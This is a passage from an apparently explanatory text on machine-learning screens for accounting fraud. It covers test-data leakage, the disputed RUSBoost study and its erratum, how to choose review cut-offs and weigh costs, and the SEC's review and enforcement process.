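Explanations are also unstable when inputs are correlated. Large companies tend to have high sales, assets and debts, so a tree can often use one in place of another with little effect on its accuracy. Bertomeu and colleagues warn that the fitting procedure may select one variable over another because of how it works, and they found that the important variables differed somewhat between algorithms. RUSBoost's random draws add more variation. A modeller can retrain the ensemble several times and tell reviewers only the reasons that recur, although a recurring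 reason can still be irrelevant to fraud.

Researchers have begun to apply such tools, known generally as explainable AI, to models that predict future misstatements. In *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning*, Parker, Jiang and colleagues used them to identify the key inputs of a model that combined raw financial data with audit and qualitative information.

A regulator could also choose a model that needs less explaining. In *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, Walker compared XGBoost, using a comprehensive set of ratios and variables, with older screens. The seven-variable F-Score "stood up quite well", and ranking companies by sales growth alone did about as well as more complicated methods for the companies at the top of the list. A reviewer can understand without software that a company was flagged for unusually fast sales growth, and knows to start with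 its revenue.

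## Testing the screen without leaking the answer

Whether an ensemble finds more fraud than a simple regression depends partly on how researchers test the two. Leakage in a test means that the training data contain information a regulator would not have had on the day it scored the companies. This makes any screen look better than it is, and it helps flexible models most, because they can memorise more of the leaked information.

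### Keeping the future out of the training data

In a review of earlier research, Zavitsanos and colleagues found that many studies had split their firm-years into training and test data at random. A model could then learn from 2006 accounts and be tested on a fraud from 2003. Random splitting can also put some years of a fraud in the training data and others in the test data. If each firm-year has an 80 per cent chance of going into the training data, a three-year fraud has a 48 per cent chance of being split this way.

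Many of these studies also tested their models on equal numbers of false and honest reports, sometimes as few as 38 of each. Suppose a screen catches 70 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 30 per cent of honest companies. On a balanced sample, 70 per cent of its flags are correct, but in a market where 0.7 per cent of firm-years are frauds, only 1.6 per cent would be correct.

Bao and colleagues avoided both mistakes in their 2020 study. They kept the natural share of frauds and left a two-year gap between the training data and each test year. They based the gap's length on a 2010 article by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, but Gow found no evidence for the figure there and wondered whether Bao's team had obtained the underlying data. A five-year gap, which he thought more consistent, would have delayed the first possible test year to 2006.

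Serial fraud, meaning one fraud that runs over several financial years, remains a problem even with a gap between the training and test data. If training stops two years before the test year, only a fraud that covers at least three years can appear in both. In Bao and colleagues' data, the median fraud lasted two years, and about one in ten lasted four years or more.

Those long frauds give an ensemble an unfair advantage. A company's total assets, debts and number of shares usually change slowly, so its accounts for 2003 look much like its accounts for 2001. Trees can isolate a small group of companies around the 2001 figures, and the same company is likely to fall into that group again in 2003. A regression with fourteen weights can't single out one company in this way. After an anonymous referee raised the problem, Bao and colleagues warned in their article that an ensemble might learn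 to recognise the fraudulent company instead of the fraudulent year.

### A fraud of 2001 to 2005, revealed in 2007

Suppose a company falsifies its accounts from 2001 to 2005, and the SEC publishes its AAER in 2007. A researcher wants to know whether a screen would have flagged the 2005 accounts, which the company filed early in 2006.

| Financial year | The company's accounts | Role when the test year is 2005 | Label available in early 2006 | Label with hindsight |
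|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | False | Training | Not fraud | Fraud |
| 2002 | False | Training | Not fraud | Fraud |
| 2003 | False | Training | Not fraud | Fraud |
| 2004 | False | None (gap) | Not fraud | Fraud |
| 2005 | False | Test | Not fraud | Fraud |
| 2006 | Honest | None (staff score the 2005 accounts early this year) | – | Not fraud |
| 2007 | Honest | None (the SEC publishes its AAER) | – | Not fraud |

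In a sound test, the model trains on the labels available in early 2006, and the researcher uses hindsight only to score its predictions for 2005. If the model trains on the hindsight labels instead, this company is already labeled a fraud three times in the training data before the model makes a prediction for 2005.

Bao and colleagues said they dealt with this by recoding a fraud's training years as not fraud whenever the fraud also had years in the test data. They acknowledged that this might put errors into the training data, since the accounts for 2001 to 2003 really were false. But a regulator in 2006 would have had the same errors. Deleting those three firm-years would not be a fair alternative, because only someone who already knew about the fraud could tell which to delete.

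The recoding rule still leaves a smaller leak. Suppose the test year is 2006 and training runs to 2004. This company is honest in 2006, so its fraud does not span the two sets, and the rule keeps its fraud labels for 2001 to 2004. But staff scoring the 2006 accounts early in 2007 might not have seen the AAER. Labeling each training firm-year by what was public on the day of scoring would fix this completely. Researchers could do this for AAERs, because the SEC's website gives their dates.

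### The result as published

Bao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their RUSBoost ensemble, which trains many small trees on balanced samples, beat two older models "by a large margin". According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, RUSBoost had an average AUC of 0.725 and an average NDCG@k of 0.049 over the test years 2003 to 2008, with k set at 1 per cent of the companies in each year. The better of the older models, based on the work of Dechow and colleagues, was a logistic regression on fourteen ratios, with an AUC of 0.672 and an NDCG@k of 0.028. RUSBoost was 7.9 per cent better on AUC and 75 per cent better on NDCG@k, the measure the team considered more useful to regulators.

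In the top 1 per cent of each year's list, about 60 companies, RUSBoost found 16 fraudulent firm-years over the six years and the regression found 9. Because these are firm-years, a fraud lasting several years could count more than once. RUSBoost's count fell from eight in 2003 to four in 2004, two in 2005, one each in 2006 and 2007, and none in 2008.

The summary table also has an unexplained number in brackets under each older model's score. If these are p-values for the gap between that model and RUSBoost, as is common in such tables, RUSBoost's lead over the regression was never statistically significant. The regression's numbers are 0.167 for AUC and 0.479 for NDCG@k, and researchers usually want 0.05 or less.

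### Seventeen frauds with two numbers

The data and code were public, so Walker, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, could rerun the study. The study's code used AAER numbers to tell which firm-years belonged to the same fraud. For each test year, it listed the AAER numbers of the frauds in the test data and set the labels of training firm-years with the same numbers to zero.

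Walker noticed that the data had two columns of numbers identifying the frauds. One held the SEC's number, and the other, which the program used, held the same number with an extra digit at the end. For 396 of the 413 frauds the extra digit was always 1, which made no difference. The other 17 had a 1 for their earlier years and a 2 for their later ones.

The car-parts maker Delphi was one of the 17. The SEC's AAER No. 2504, issued in 2006, covered its accounts for 2000 to 2004. In the second column, Delphi was numbered 25041 for 2000 and 2001 and 25042 for 2003 and 2004. The sample had no entry for 2002. When the program prepared the test for 2003, it compared 25042 with 25041, found no match and left Delphi's earlier fraud labels in place. The screen therefore trained on Delphi as a known fraud and then flagged it in 2003 and 2004. According to Walker, the screen would have missed Delphi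 in both years if the number had not changed.

The 17 frauds were 4 per cent of the total, but they produced 10 of the screen's 16 successes. To measure their effect, Walker put the SEC's original numbers back into the second column and ran the authors' program unchanged.

| Fraudulent firm-years in the top 1% | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
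| Published | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 4.5% |
| Walker's rerun, original data | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 4.2% |
| Walker's rerun, SEC numbers restored | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2.5% |

Walker did not know why his first rerun found 15 instead of 16. Restoring the numbers caused all of the larger drop, from 15 to 9, and left the ensemble's precision just below the 2.63 per cent that Bao and colleagues had reported for the regression.

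### The authors' defence

Before publishing his critique, Walker wrote to the authors to ask about the second column. Bin Ke replied for the group that they counted a fraud as serial only if its years were consecutive in their sample, a condition their article had not mentioned. Some years were missing from the sample because Compustat lacked one of the 28 items they needed, such as interest expense or new long-term debt. It is hard to see a reason for the condition, since a missing value in a database has no bearing on how long a fraud lasted or when the SEC learned of it.

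Walker also found that missing values were handled inconsistently. The authors filled in zero when any of four items was missing, including taxes payable and preferred stock, but dropped the firm-year when other items were missing. They replied that filling in those four was common practice in accounting research. That may be so, but the different treatment created the breaks in the 17 frauds.

Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) defended their article in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”*. They re-examined the missing values and the serial frauds and concluded that neither changed their findings. They called recoding every spanning fraud "Walker's approach", although it was the method their article had described.

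One of their objections was that Walker had not chosen a new number of trees after changing the training labels. When they did so, the count of fraudulent firm-years rose only from Walker's 9 to 10.

They also complained that Walker had reported only one test period, when the article contained others. In *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, Walker (2021) answered that the article itself had called 2003 to 2008 its primary test sample. He added that extending the test to 2014 favored neither model, because the ensemble and the regression each found three more firm-years.

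Their most interesting objection concerned timing. A fraud can become public well before the SEC publishes an AAER, as Computer Associates' did. If the fraud of 2001 to 2003 came to light during the training period, a regulator scoring the 2005 accounts would already have known about it, and setting those labels to zero would make the test too strict. The objection is fair, and the long delays before most AAERs suggest that such cases are common.

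Gow replied that some exposed frauds never lead to an AAER, so a screen that learns from early publicity is predicting something different from what the authors said it predicted. Gow also pointed out that they had not checked when each fraud became public. They had kept the labels of frauds with a missing year in Compustat, and nobody has explained why a missing year would coincide with a newspaper story or a confession.

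Their reply also contained figures that overturned the main result. With all the spanning frauds recoded, RUSBoost had an NDCG@k of 0.0237 for 2003 to 2008, lower than the regression's 0.0273.

### The erratum

In August 2022 the Journal of Accounting Research published the authors' erratum, which Klein (2023) quotes in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*. The authors explained that they had meant to recode every spanning fraud, but an error in their posted programs left about 10 per cent of those cases in the training period unchanged, which "helped model performance".

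| Measure, 2003–2008 | RUSBoost, published | Regression, published | RUSBoost, corrected | Regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.672 | 0.7228 | About 0.671 |
| NDCG@k, top 1% | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.0237 | 0.0273 |
| Fraudulent firm-years in the top 1% | 16 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

The regression's corrected AUC can be calculated from Gow's statement that RUSBoost was 7.7 per cent ahead after the correction. On NDCG@k, RUSBoost went from 75 per cent ahead to 13 per cent behind.

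RUSBoost found ten frauds to the regression's eight but still scored lower, so the regression must have ranked its eight higher in the lists. For an office that reads every file in the top 1 per cent, the number of frauds found matters more than the score. But a count of about ten can easily vary by three in either direction by chance, so a lead of two is weak evidence that RUSBoost is better. Gow reports that Walker later argued for a further correction, which would put both models at eight.

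Walker and Gow also questioned the article's use of 3,000 trees. When they chose the number using only the earlier years set aside for validation, they got 1,000 and 900. Gow did not allege that the authors had chosen the number by looking at the test years, which would have been another form of leakage, but he thought the discrepancy gave an unfortunate impression.

### The authors' remaining case

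The correction barely changed the AUC, as the authors fairly pointed out. RUSBoost still led the regression by about 0.72 to 0.67, and the textbook chapter *Prediction* got a similar average for RUSBoost with its own program and settings. RUSBoost's overall ranking performance therefore did not depend on the 17 frauds. But the authors had argued in 2020 that a regulator should care more about the top of the list, where RUSBoost no longer led the regression.

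The erratum also gave more emphasis to the test years 2003 to 2005, in which RUSBoost still had the highest NDCG@k of the models compared. A reasonable argument for ending the test in 2005 is that later frauds have had less time to come to light, so a test on later years would count more correct flags as false alarms.

Gow was not persuaded by the erratum. It said that the 2020 article had called 2003 to 2005 the cleanest period, which he considered an impossible reading of the article. The 2015 draft did stop at 2005, but partly because the authors then had AAERs only up to September 2010. By the time of publication, they had collected AAERs up to the end of 2018, according to the data page that Bao and colleagues maintain, so a fraud committed in 2008 had had ten years to come to light. Results for a test period are also weaker evidence when researchers emphasise that period after seeing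 the results for a longer one. In Walker's rerun with the SEC's numbers restored, eight of the nine successes fell between 2003 and 2005, so emphasising those years also favoured the screen.

The 2015 draft also had a leak. It had no rule for serial fraud, and Gow notes that its training data included frauds that were also in the test years. Its results, including the AUC of 0.747 for a regression on raw figures, are therefore probably too high as well. This weakens the case for raw figures over expert ratios, because a model given a company's size and share count can more easily recognise the same company when it appears again.

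### Retraction, republication and the journal's inquiry

Walker disputed the erratum's explanation in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article* (2022), writing that he had found no error in the program. The problem was in the data, where someone had given 17 frauds two numbers each, and neither the article nor the authors' first reply had disclosed it. Walker asked the journal to investigate possible research misconduct.

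Gow considered whether the article should stand. The Committee on Publication Ethics advises journal editors to consider a retraction when a major error makes the findings unreliable, whether or not anyone acted improperly. Its guidelines also allow a journal to retract an article and publish a corrected version at the same time. Gow favoured some form of retraction, and argued that readers who read the article and then the erratum could easily miss that the main finding no longer held.

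He also tried to reproduce the error. He needed about 14 lines of code to find the breaks in each fraud and attach a new digit after every break, and he found it hard to see how anyone could do this by accident. He asked the authors to show how it had happened. His code missed one case, in which two AAERs covered the same company, one for 1997 to 2002 and the other for only 2000 and 2001. The authors' program kept one AAER per firm-year, chosen more or less at random, so the shorter case could interrupt the longer one and make it look like two frauds.

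Gow had replicated many papers and suspected that such problems were common. If so, there was less reason to single out this article. The journal required authors to share data and code, and without that rule nobody outside the team could have found the second column. A regulator's private model doesn't get this check from outsiders, so the regulator's own staff would have to do it.

The journal sent Walker its inquiry report on 5 June 2023. The only public account is Klein's, and he edits Econ Journal Watch, which published Walker's critiques. By his account, two reviewers judged that research misconduct had not been definitively established, the senior editors agreed, and the journal closed the case. Klein did not allege misconduct either, but he objected that the 1,077-word report did not explain how 17 frauds had come to have two numbers each.

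The article does not appear to have been retracted or corrected again since then. On their data page, the authors now say that they use the SEC's own number to handle serial fraud. They still ask users to cite the 2020 article, and they do not mention the erratum there.

### Labels with dates

The Zavitsanos team ran a stricter test, which gave each label a date. Their data covered 32,443 annual reports from 1998 to 2008, about 1 per cent of them misstated. Each report came with the 28 raw items from Bao and colleagues' data, 14 further ratios and changes, and the text in which managers discuss the year's results. The team compared a support vector machine with logistic regression, and in both they penalised missed misstatements more heavily than false alarms.

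The researchers measured success by R-precision, which sets the length of the list equal to the number of misstatements in the test year. Restatements identified 41 misstated reports in 2003, so the researchers took the 41 reports with the highest scores and counted how many were among the misstated ones. Because the two numbers are equal, precision and recall are the same.

The researchers first assumed that everyone learned of a misstatement as soon as it occurred. In this test, models that read the text did much better than models that used the financial figures. To check how far the text models were merely recognising companies, the researchers trained a model on company names alone. It did almost as well as the models that read the full text.

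The text models lost their advantage once the team relabelled the misstatements that nobody would yet have known about. Models using text, figures or both all did about equally badly, and the support vector machine was no better than logistic regression.

Leaving a gap of one or two years between the training and test data did not help, with either three or five years of training data. A gap discards recent years, including the misstatements already discovered in them. Dated labels keep those cases and treat only the undiscovered ones as honest, which is closer to a regulator's position. The study did not include RUSBoost or any other ensemble, so it does not show whether ensembles beat regression. Most of its restatements also probably involved no fraud, and honest mistakes may leave fewer traces in the accounts than fraud does.

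### Later comparisons

More recent work has not given complicated models a clear win. Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *Catch me if you can*, built a score from Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many collections of numbers. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is about:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

About 30 per cent of the numbers in a set of accounts should begin with 1, and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. People who invent figures often spread the first digits too evenly, so a large departure from this pattern is a reason to look closer.

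Chakrabarty and colleagues call this the AB-score, and the ABF-score combines it with the older F-Score. They report that the ABF-score was the most accurate on several measures. Researchers can count first digits without knowing which companies committed fraud, so the AB-score uses no fraud labels that could leak. The F-Score is based on known misstatements, so any test of the ABF-score still needs the precautions described above.

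In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst compared seven fraud models by weighing the benefit of catching a fraud against the cost of flagging an honest company. Even the best models produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they caught. For investors, the only models worth using were the F-Score at stricter cut-offs and the M-Score, an older model built on accounting ratios. Beneish devised the M-Score, which is a reason for some caution about its good result.

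*Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025), the broadest recent comparison of machine learning with regression, covers 48,746 firm-years of listed Chinese companies from 2007 to 2022, of which 6,790 count as fraud. It compares logistic regression with nine machine-learning models. Random forests, RUSBoost and LightGBM (a version of gradient boosting) had better AUCs and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, but logistic regression and support vector machines often found a larger share of the frauds. No machine-learning model had a precision above 10 per cent.

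The last figure, a precision below 10 per cent, is difficult to interpret. Frauds make up 14 per cent of the firm-years, so picking companies at random should give a precision of about 14 per cent. A precision lower than that would make the screen worse than chance, which contradicts the good AUCs. The test data may have contained a smaller share of frauds than the full sample, which would explain the low precision. Until that is clear, the figure shouldn't be used to estimate how a screen would perform in practice.

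The study also used random splits. Unless these kept all of a company's years together, different years of the same fraud appeared in both the training and the test data, which would have helped the flexible models most. The ensembles' higher AUCs may therefore be partly due to leakage. Regression was competitive on recall even though the test may have favoured the ensembles.

### What advantage survives

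On American data, the ensemble's remaining advantage is a better overall ranking. In a market of 7,400 companies, the corrected AUCs mean that about 2,050 honest companies rank above the average fraud under RUSBoost, compared with about 2,430 under the regression. A small staff working from the top of the list would rarely notice this improvement of nearly 400 places, because the top 1 per cent contains only 74 companies. The correction left the gap in AUC almost unchanged, so if the bracketed 0.167 in the published table is a p-value, even this gain could be due to chance.

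An office that uses the score differently could still benefit from a better ranking in the middle of the list. It would help staff who already intend to review half of all companies and need to choose which half. It would also help staff who combine the score with tips, restatements and changes of auditor, since a company ranked 400th with a credible tip against it may deserve attention before one ranked 40th without any. Nobody in this dispute tested either use.

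The ensembles might also do better with more kinds of data. Bertomeu's team found that gradient boosting beat logistic regression when it could combine accounting figures with audit and market data, although much of its success came from detecting misstatements already under way. Bao and colleagues gave RUSBoost almost only figures from the annual accounts, which may contain too little evidence of fraud for any method to use. A regulator could test this with evidence that researchers don't have, such as tips and the results of past reviews. It would have to record when it learned each fact, or its test would leak the answer too.

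## Deciding how many companies to review

Once a screen has ranked the companies, someone must choose a cut-off, which is how far down the list staff will read. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bao and colleagues set it at the top 1 per cent because, judging by AAERs, fewer than 1 per cent of companies commit fraud in a typical year. This makes the list about as long as the number of known frauds, which is convenient for a test. But a regulator also has to consider how many reviews its staff can do and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

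### The workload at 1 and 5 per cent

Walker's figures imply the size of each test year. In 2003, eight correct flags gave a precision of 13.3 per cent, so the list had 60 names, or 1 per cent of a market of about 6,000 companies. Over the six test years, the lists contain about 355 names from some 35,500 firm-years. If frauds were as common in those years as in the whole dataset (0.66 per cent), there were about 234 fraudulent firm-years to find. The true number may be lower because AAERs became scarcer towards 2008, in which case the recall figures below are too low.

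By the corrected count, RUSBoost's top 1 per cent contained 10 of them and the regression's contained 8. Gow gives no corrected count for the top 5 per cent, so the last two rows of the table are estimates. The low estimate assumes that names below the top 1 per cent are no better than a random draw, and the high estimate assumes that they are as good as the names in the top 1 per cent.

| List | Reviews over six years | Frauds found | Precision | Recall | Reviews per fraud found |
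|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 355 | 2.3 | 0.7% | 1% | 152 |
| Regression, top 1% | 355 | 8 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 44 |
| RUSBoost, top 1% | 355 | 10 | 2.8% | 4.3% | 36 |
| RUSBoost, top 5%, low estimate | 1,775 | 19 | 1.1% | 8% | 93 |
| RUSBoost, top 5%, high estimate | 1,775 | 50 | 2.8% | 21% | 36 |

The decision to lengthen the list should depend only on what the extra names add. Going from 1 to 5 per cent adds 1,420 reviews and between 9 and 40 frauds, or one fraud for every 36 to 158 extra reviews. Even on the high estimate, nearly four-fifths of the known frauds stay off the list.

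The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance completes about 11 annual-report reviews a year for each member of staff. In a market of 7,400 companies, reviewing the top 1 per cent would mean 74 reviews, a year's work for about seven people. Reviewing the top 5 per cent would mean 370 reviews and take about 33 people. Both staffing estimates are probably too high, since the same staff also handle other filings. The division could fit either list into its present workload, but investigators in Enforcement, who need documents and witnesses for every case, could not take on 370 new companies a year.

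The yield also varies widely from year to year. In Walker's rerun with the SEC's fraud numbers, precision was 6.7 per cent in 2003 and 5.0 per cent in 2004. From 2006 to 2008, about 177 reviews would have found one fraud.

### The same screen with fewer frauds

Precision depends on how common fraud is as well as on the model. If r is the share of frauds that the screen flags, f the share of honest companies that it flags, and π the share of all companies that are frauds, then:

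Precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

For RUSBoost's top 1 per cent, r is 4.3 per cent, f is 0.98 per cent and π is 0.66 per cent, which gives the precision of 2.8 per cent in the table. If fraud becomes half as common and the model performs as before, π falls to 0.33 per cent and precision to 1.4 per cent. Staff then need 70 reviews to find a fraud instead of 36. The AUC doesn't change, so a regulator that tracked only the AUC would miss this increase in workload.

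Two accounts of Beneish and Vorst's study show the same effect with larger numbers, using a screen that catches 70 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 40 per cent of honest companies. The Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, applies these rates to 10,000 companies, of which 60 are frauds. The screen catches 42 frauds and flags 3,976 honest companies, or 95 false alarms for each fraud caught. Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, applies the rates to the study's own sample of about 310 fraudulent companies and 136,000 non-fraud observations. The screen then catches 217 frauds and raises about 54,400 false alarms, or 251 for each fraud caught.

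Part of that difference arises because Beneish counts a fraudulent company once, however many years its fraud lasted, but seems to count an honest company once for every year the screen flags it. This is fair to someone who has to deal with each false alarm, but it means his ratio isn't directly comparable with the firm-year figures in the table above.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Whether 36 reviews per fraud is good value depends on three costs. Let S be the staff cost of one review, H the average harm to an honest company that staff review, and B the loss that investors avoid if staff catch a fraud. If a company has a probability p of being a fraud, reviewing it is worthwhile when pB is greater than S + (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

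p > (S + H) / (B + H)

In an invented but plausible example, a review costs $30,000 in staff time and catching a fraud saves investors $20 million. Most honest companies lose little more than the time it takes to answer a letter, but a few go through a full investigation, so the average harm to an honest company is $200,000. The threshold is then 0.23/20.2, or 1.1 per cent. On these figures, reviewing the top 1 per cent of companies is clearly worthwhile. Extending the review to the top 5 per cent is worthwhile on the high estimate but not on the low one, where only about 0.6 per cent of the additional companies are frauds.

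If the frauds are at small companies and catching one saves only $5 million, the threshold rises to 4.4 per cent, and reviewing even the top 1 per cent costs more than it saves on average. A regulator that wants to protect investors' money should therefore rank companies by p multiplied by B, not p alone. A 1 per cent chance of a $500 million loss deserves attention before a 5 per cent chance of a $2 million one. The drawback is that small companies, which few other people are watching, would move down the list.

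B is the hardest of the three to estimate. The share price of Wirecard, a German payments company, fell 87 per cent in one week of June 2020, but it would also have fallen if the fraud had been discovered earlier. Earlier discovery would have saved the money that people put into the company between the date when a screen could have flagged it and the date of the collapse. A fraud that the screen misses may also be found in other ways, so the benefit of a screen is often that it finds the fraud sooner. In research that Walker cites, auditors accounted for 10 per cent of detected frauds and the SEC for 7 per cent, while employees, the media and other regulators uncovered many of the rest.

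Anyone who publishes a cut-off implicitly chooses how costly a missed fraud is relative to a false alarm. Beneish's M-Score adds up eight weighted accounting ratios and flags companies that score above −1.78. A score of −1.78 corresponds to an estimated fraud probability of about 3.8 per cent, so the cut-off is appropriate if a missed fraud costs about 26 times as much as a false alarm.

A lower cut-off would catch more of Beneish's own examples. The Indian company Satyam, whose shares lost 94 per cent of their value in January 2009 after it admitted inflating its profits, scored 0.70 on its 2007 accounts and −1.84 on its 2008 accounts. A slightly lower cut-off would have caught both years. Carillion, a British construction company that later collapsed, scored −2.11 for 2016. WorldCom scored −2.65 for 2001, during one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. Beneish puts the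 market average for 1990 at about −2.6, so a cut-off low enough to catch WorldCom might flag about half of all companies.

### Who pays for a false alarm

Beneish and Vorst estimated the costs separately for auditors, investors and regulators. Most earlier comparisons of fraud models had used the AUC, which in Beneish's view treats a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally costly, or had assigned the same cost to every fraud, even one as large as Enron's.

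For an auditor, catching a fraud at a client saves $156 million on average, and a false alarm costs $1.2 million. Catching the study's 217 frauds saves about $34 billion, but the 54,400 false alarms cost about $65 billion. The auditor breaks even at 130 false alarms per fraud caught.

With exactly the same screen, the auditor would therefore make a profit in the Kelley example, which has 95 false alarms per fraud, and at RUSBoost's top 1 per cent, which has 35. But the averages depend on a few enormous frauds. The median saving is only $6.5 million and the median false alarm costs $0.3 million, so for a typical fraud the auditor breaks even at about 22 false alarms and loses money in all three examples. A large audit firm could reasonably go by the average, but only if its screen catches enormous frauds as readily as small ones, and WorldCom is a reason to doubt that. Beneish and Vorst found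 all seven models too costly for auditors, even among companies more likely to misreport, so these rough estimates probably make the screens look more profitable than they are.

Auditors also have a legal reason for caution. Beneish recalls that from 1999 onwards, lawyers at Arthur Andersen and two other large accounting firms worried about litigation over false positives, and that the firms would not use fraud models unless the models produced fewer of them. He tried to improve the M-Score for the firms but failed, because catching more frauds always produced more false positives. According to the Kelley School, newer models catch nearly twice the share of frauds that the M-Score does but wrongly flag far more companies.

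An investor can act on a flag without accusing anyone. A pension fund that avoids 300 suspicious companies loses only the returns it would have earned on the honest ones, though that loss is large enough to matter. In an earlier version of the study, Beneish and Vorst found that the models other than the M-Score and the F-Score paid off for investors only among companies at extreme risk of misreporting.

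Short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also have to get the timing right. *Prediction* gives the example of Matt Earl, who bet against Wirecard in November 2015, when its shares cost €46.50. He was right about the fraud, but by August 2018 the price had reached €227.72, and he had already given up his position, probably at a large loss. Another short-seller, Carson Block, complained that screens produce "a lot of false positives". Short-sellers need a short list of companies and some reason to think that a fraud will soon be exposed.

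Regulators benefit most from the models, several of which were worth using for them, for two reasons. First, they can open only so many investigations, which limits the number of false alarms they can act on, so a screen that flags 40 per cent of the market doesn't lead to 3,000 investigations. Second, a wrongly suspected company suffers fairly little harm. If the SEC refuses a request for records under the Freedom of Information Act, outsiders may infer that it is investigating the company, but Beneish and Vorst found the resulting loss of market value relatively low.

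The first reason calls for some caution because it comes from the regulator's budget, not the quality of the screen. *Prediction* points out that a regulator with the staff for ten investigations should open them on the ten companies most likely to be frauds, so the model's performance further down the list matters little. In practice a regulator needs two cut-offs. It can send questions to several hundred companies, because a letter is cheap and does little harm, and keep full investigations for the few whose answers don't satisfy the reviewer.

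### "Five times better than random"

The SEC has published one performance figure for a screen of this general kind. In 2017, Bauguess reported that the agency's two-stage screen of investment advisers, run on past data, was "five times better than random" at finding language that could merit a referral to Enforcement. The figure covers both stages together. The first stage finds the themes in each adviser's filings and counts words that have negative meanings in finance, without using any record of past misconduct.

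Bauguess did not say how common such language is. Without that base rate, the same multiple could describe a very good screen or a mediocre one.

| Share of filings that merit a referral | Precision at five times random | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 39 |
| 3% | 15% | 6 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 |

He also did not say how long the list was. A screen that is five times better than random finds 5 per cent of the cases if that multiple is measured over the top 1 per cent of filings, and half of them if it is measured over the top 10 per cent. RUSBoost's corrected result is 4.3 times better than random over the top 1 per cent, but it still produces 35 false alarms for each fraud it finds and misses 96 per cent of the known frauds.

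Random selection is a low standard, because examiners did not choose advisers at random before they had a model. A useful test would compare the model's choices with those experienced staff would have made by themselves. Because the second stage learned from past examinations, testing it on similar examinations would raise its score for matching the examiners' earlier habits. Bauguess also gave no figure for the screen's false positives. A count of the cases credited to CIRA, the SEC's screening system for listed companies, would likewise omit the flags that did not lead to a case.

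### What outsiders would need to see

To let outsiders judge a screen, a regulator would have to publish the following for each year:

- the number of companies it scored, and the number above a cut-off that it fixed in advance
- how many of the flagged companies staff reviewed, and how many of those reviews ended in no action, a correction, a referral or a charge
- the same results for a random sample of companies that the screen did not flag
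- the average staff time per review

The first two give the precision, and the third gives an estimate of what the screen missed. None of them would reveal the model's variables or weights.

In a market of 7,400 companies, a screen might flag 74, and reviews might confirm fraud at two of them, a precision of 2.7 per cent. Staff also review 300 of the other 7,326 companies, chosen at random, and find three frauds, or 1 per cent. At that rate, the screen probably missed about 73 frauds, so its recall is 2 out of 75, or about 3 per cent. The fraud rate among the flagged companies is 2.7 times the 1 per cent base rate in the random sample.

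In the same market, the reviews could by chance have found one fraud or seven instead of three, so the 95 per cent range for missed frauds is wide, at about 15 to 210 a year. If staff repeat the exercise for five years and find 15 frauds in 1,500 reviews, the range narrows to about 40 to 120 a year.

Researchers have had to estimate hidden fraud less directly. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* lists three earlier approaches: models that predict misconduct, surveys of companies, and statistical methods that treat committing a fraud and getting caught as separate events. All three depend on assumptions that are hard to test. The collapse of Arthur Andersen came closer to a random check, but regulators can't rely on such events.

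The sample only works if staff treat flagged and unflagged companies alike. A reviewer who knows a company was flagged will look harder and find more, which makes the screen seem better than it is. The regulator should therefore mix the two groups and withhold the scores until reviewers have finished. That conflicts with the practice of telling reviewers why a company scored high, so staff would have to make a first assessment before reading the explanation.

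Three hundred extra reviews would take about 27 people a year, roughly four times the work of reviewing the flagged companies. But the SEC must review companies every three years, which already comes to about 2,500 reviews a year regardless of a screen's results. If the SEC chose 300 of those at random and recorded their results separately, the check would take very little extra staff time.

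## Turning a flag into an enforcement case

A flag gives the SEC's staff a company's name and a reason to read its accounts. To bring a case, they need documents, witnesses and the approval of the SEC's commissioners, and getting these can take years. Most flags should not lead to a case, because even a good screen flags dozens of honest companies for each fraud.

### Dashboards and breakpoints

CIRA, the set of dashboards that absorbed the AQM, lets staff list the companies that meet criteria they choose. Staff can adjust what Ceresney called "breakpoints", the values at which a metric counts as abnormal.

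Suppose a reviewer is looking for overvalued inventory. She asks for companies whose inventory grew at least 20 percentage points faster than their sales, and gets 400 names. That is too many to read, so she raises the breakpoint to 40 points and gets 150. She then keeps only the companies that changed auditor in the past year, which leaves 20. She can explain every step to a colleague, which she couldn't do with an ensemble of 300 trees. But each step drops any fraud that doesn't meet its condition, and she can't tell from the dashboard how many she has lost.

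With roughly 100 metrics, CIRA can also flag many honest companies by chance. If each metric's breakpoint caught 1 per cent of honest companies, and the metrics were independent of each other, 63 per cent of honest companies would cross at least one breakpoint, or about 4,700 in a market of 7,400 honest companies. Staff would have to require four abnormal metrics at once to flag fewer than 2 per cent. Real metrics overlap, so fewer honest companies would cross at least one breakpoint than this calculation suggests, but more would cross four. A reviewer who tries one dashboard after another will still eventually find something odd about most companies, so it is safer to fix the criteria before looking at the names.

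### From a list to a subpoena

Someone then reads the filing, its notes and the accounts for earlier years. A reviewer in Corporation Finance can send the company a comment letter. Enforcement staff can open a "matter under inquiry", a preliminary file that lets them spend some time on the company. They can ask for documents at this stage, but the company may refuse. They need a formal order of investigation to subpoena documents and testimony.

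The carpet maker Interface, one of the first companies charged in a data-led programme, described the process in its filings. In November 2017, the SEC wrote to ask it to voluntarily hand over documents about how it had calculated and rounded its earnings per share from 2014 to 2017. Subpoenas followed in February 2018, July 2018 and April 2019. The SEC announced a settlement in September 2020, almost three years after the first letter.

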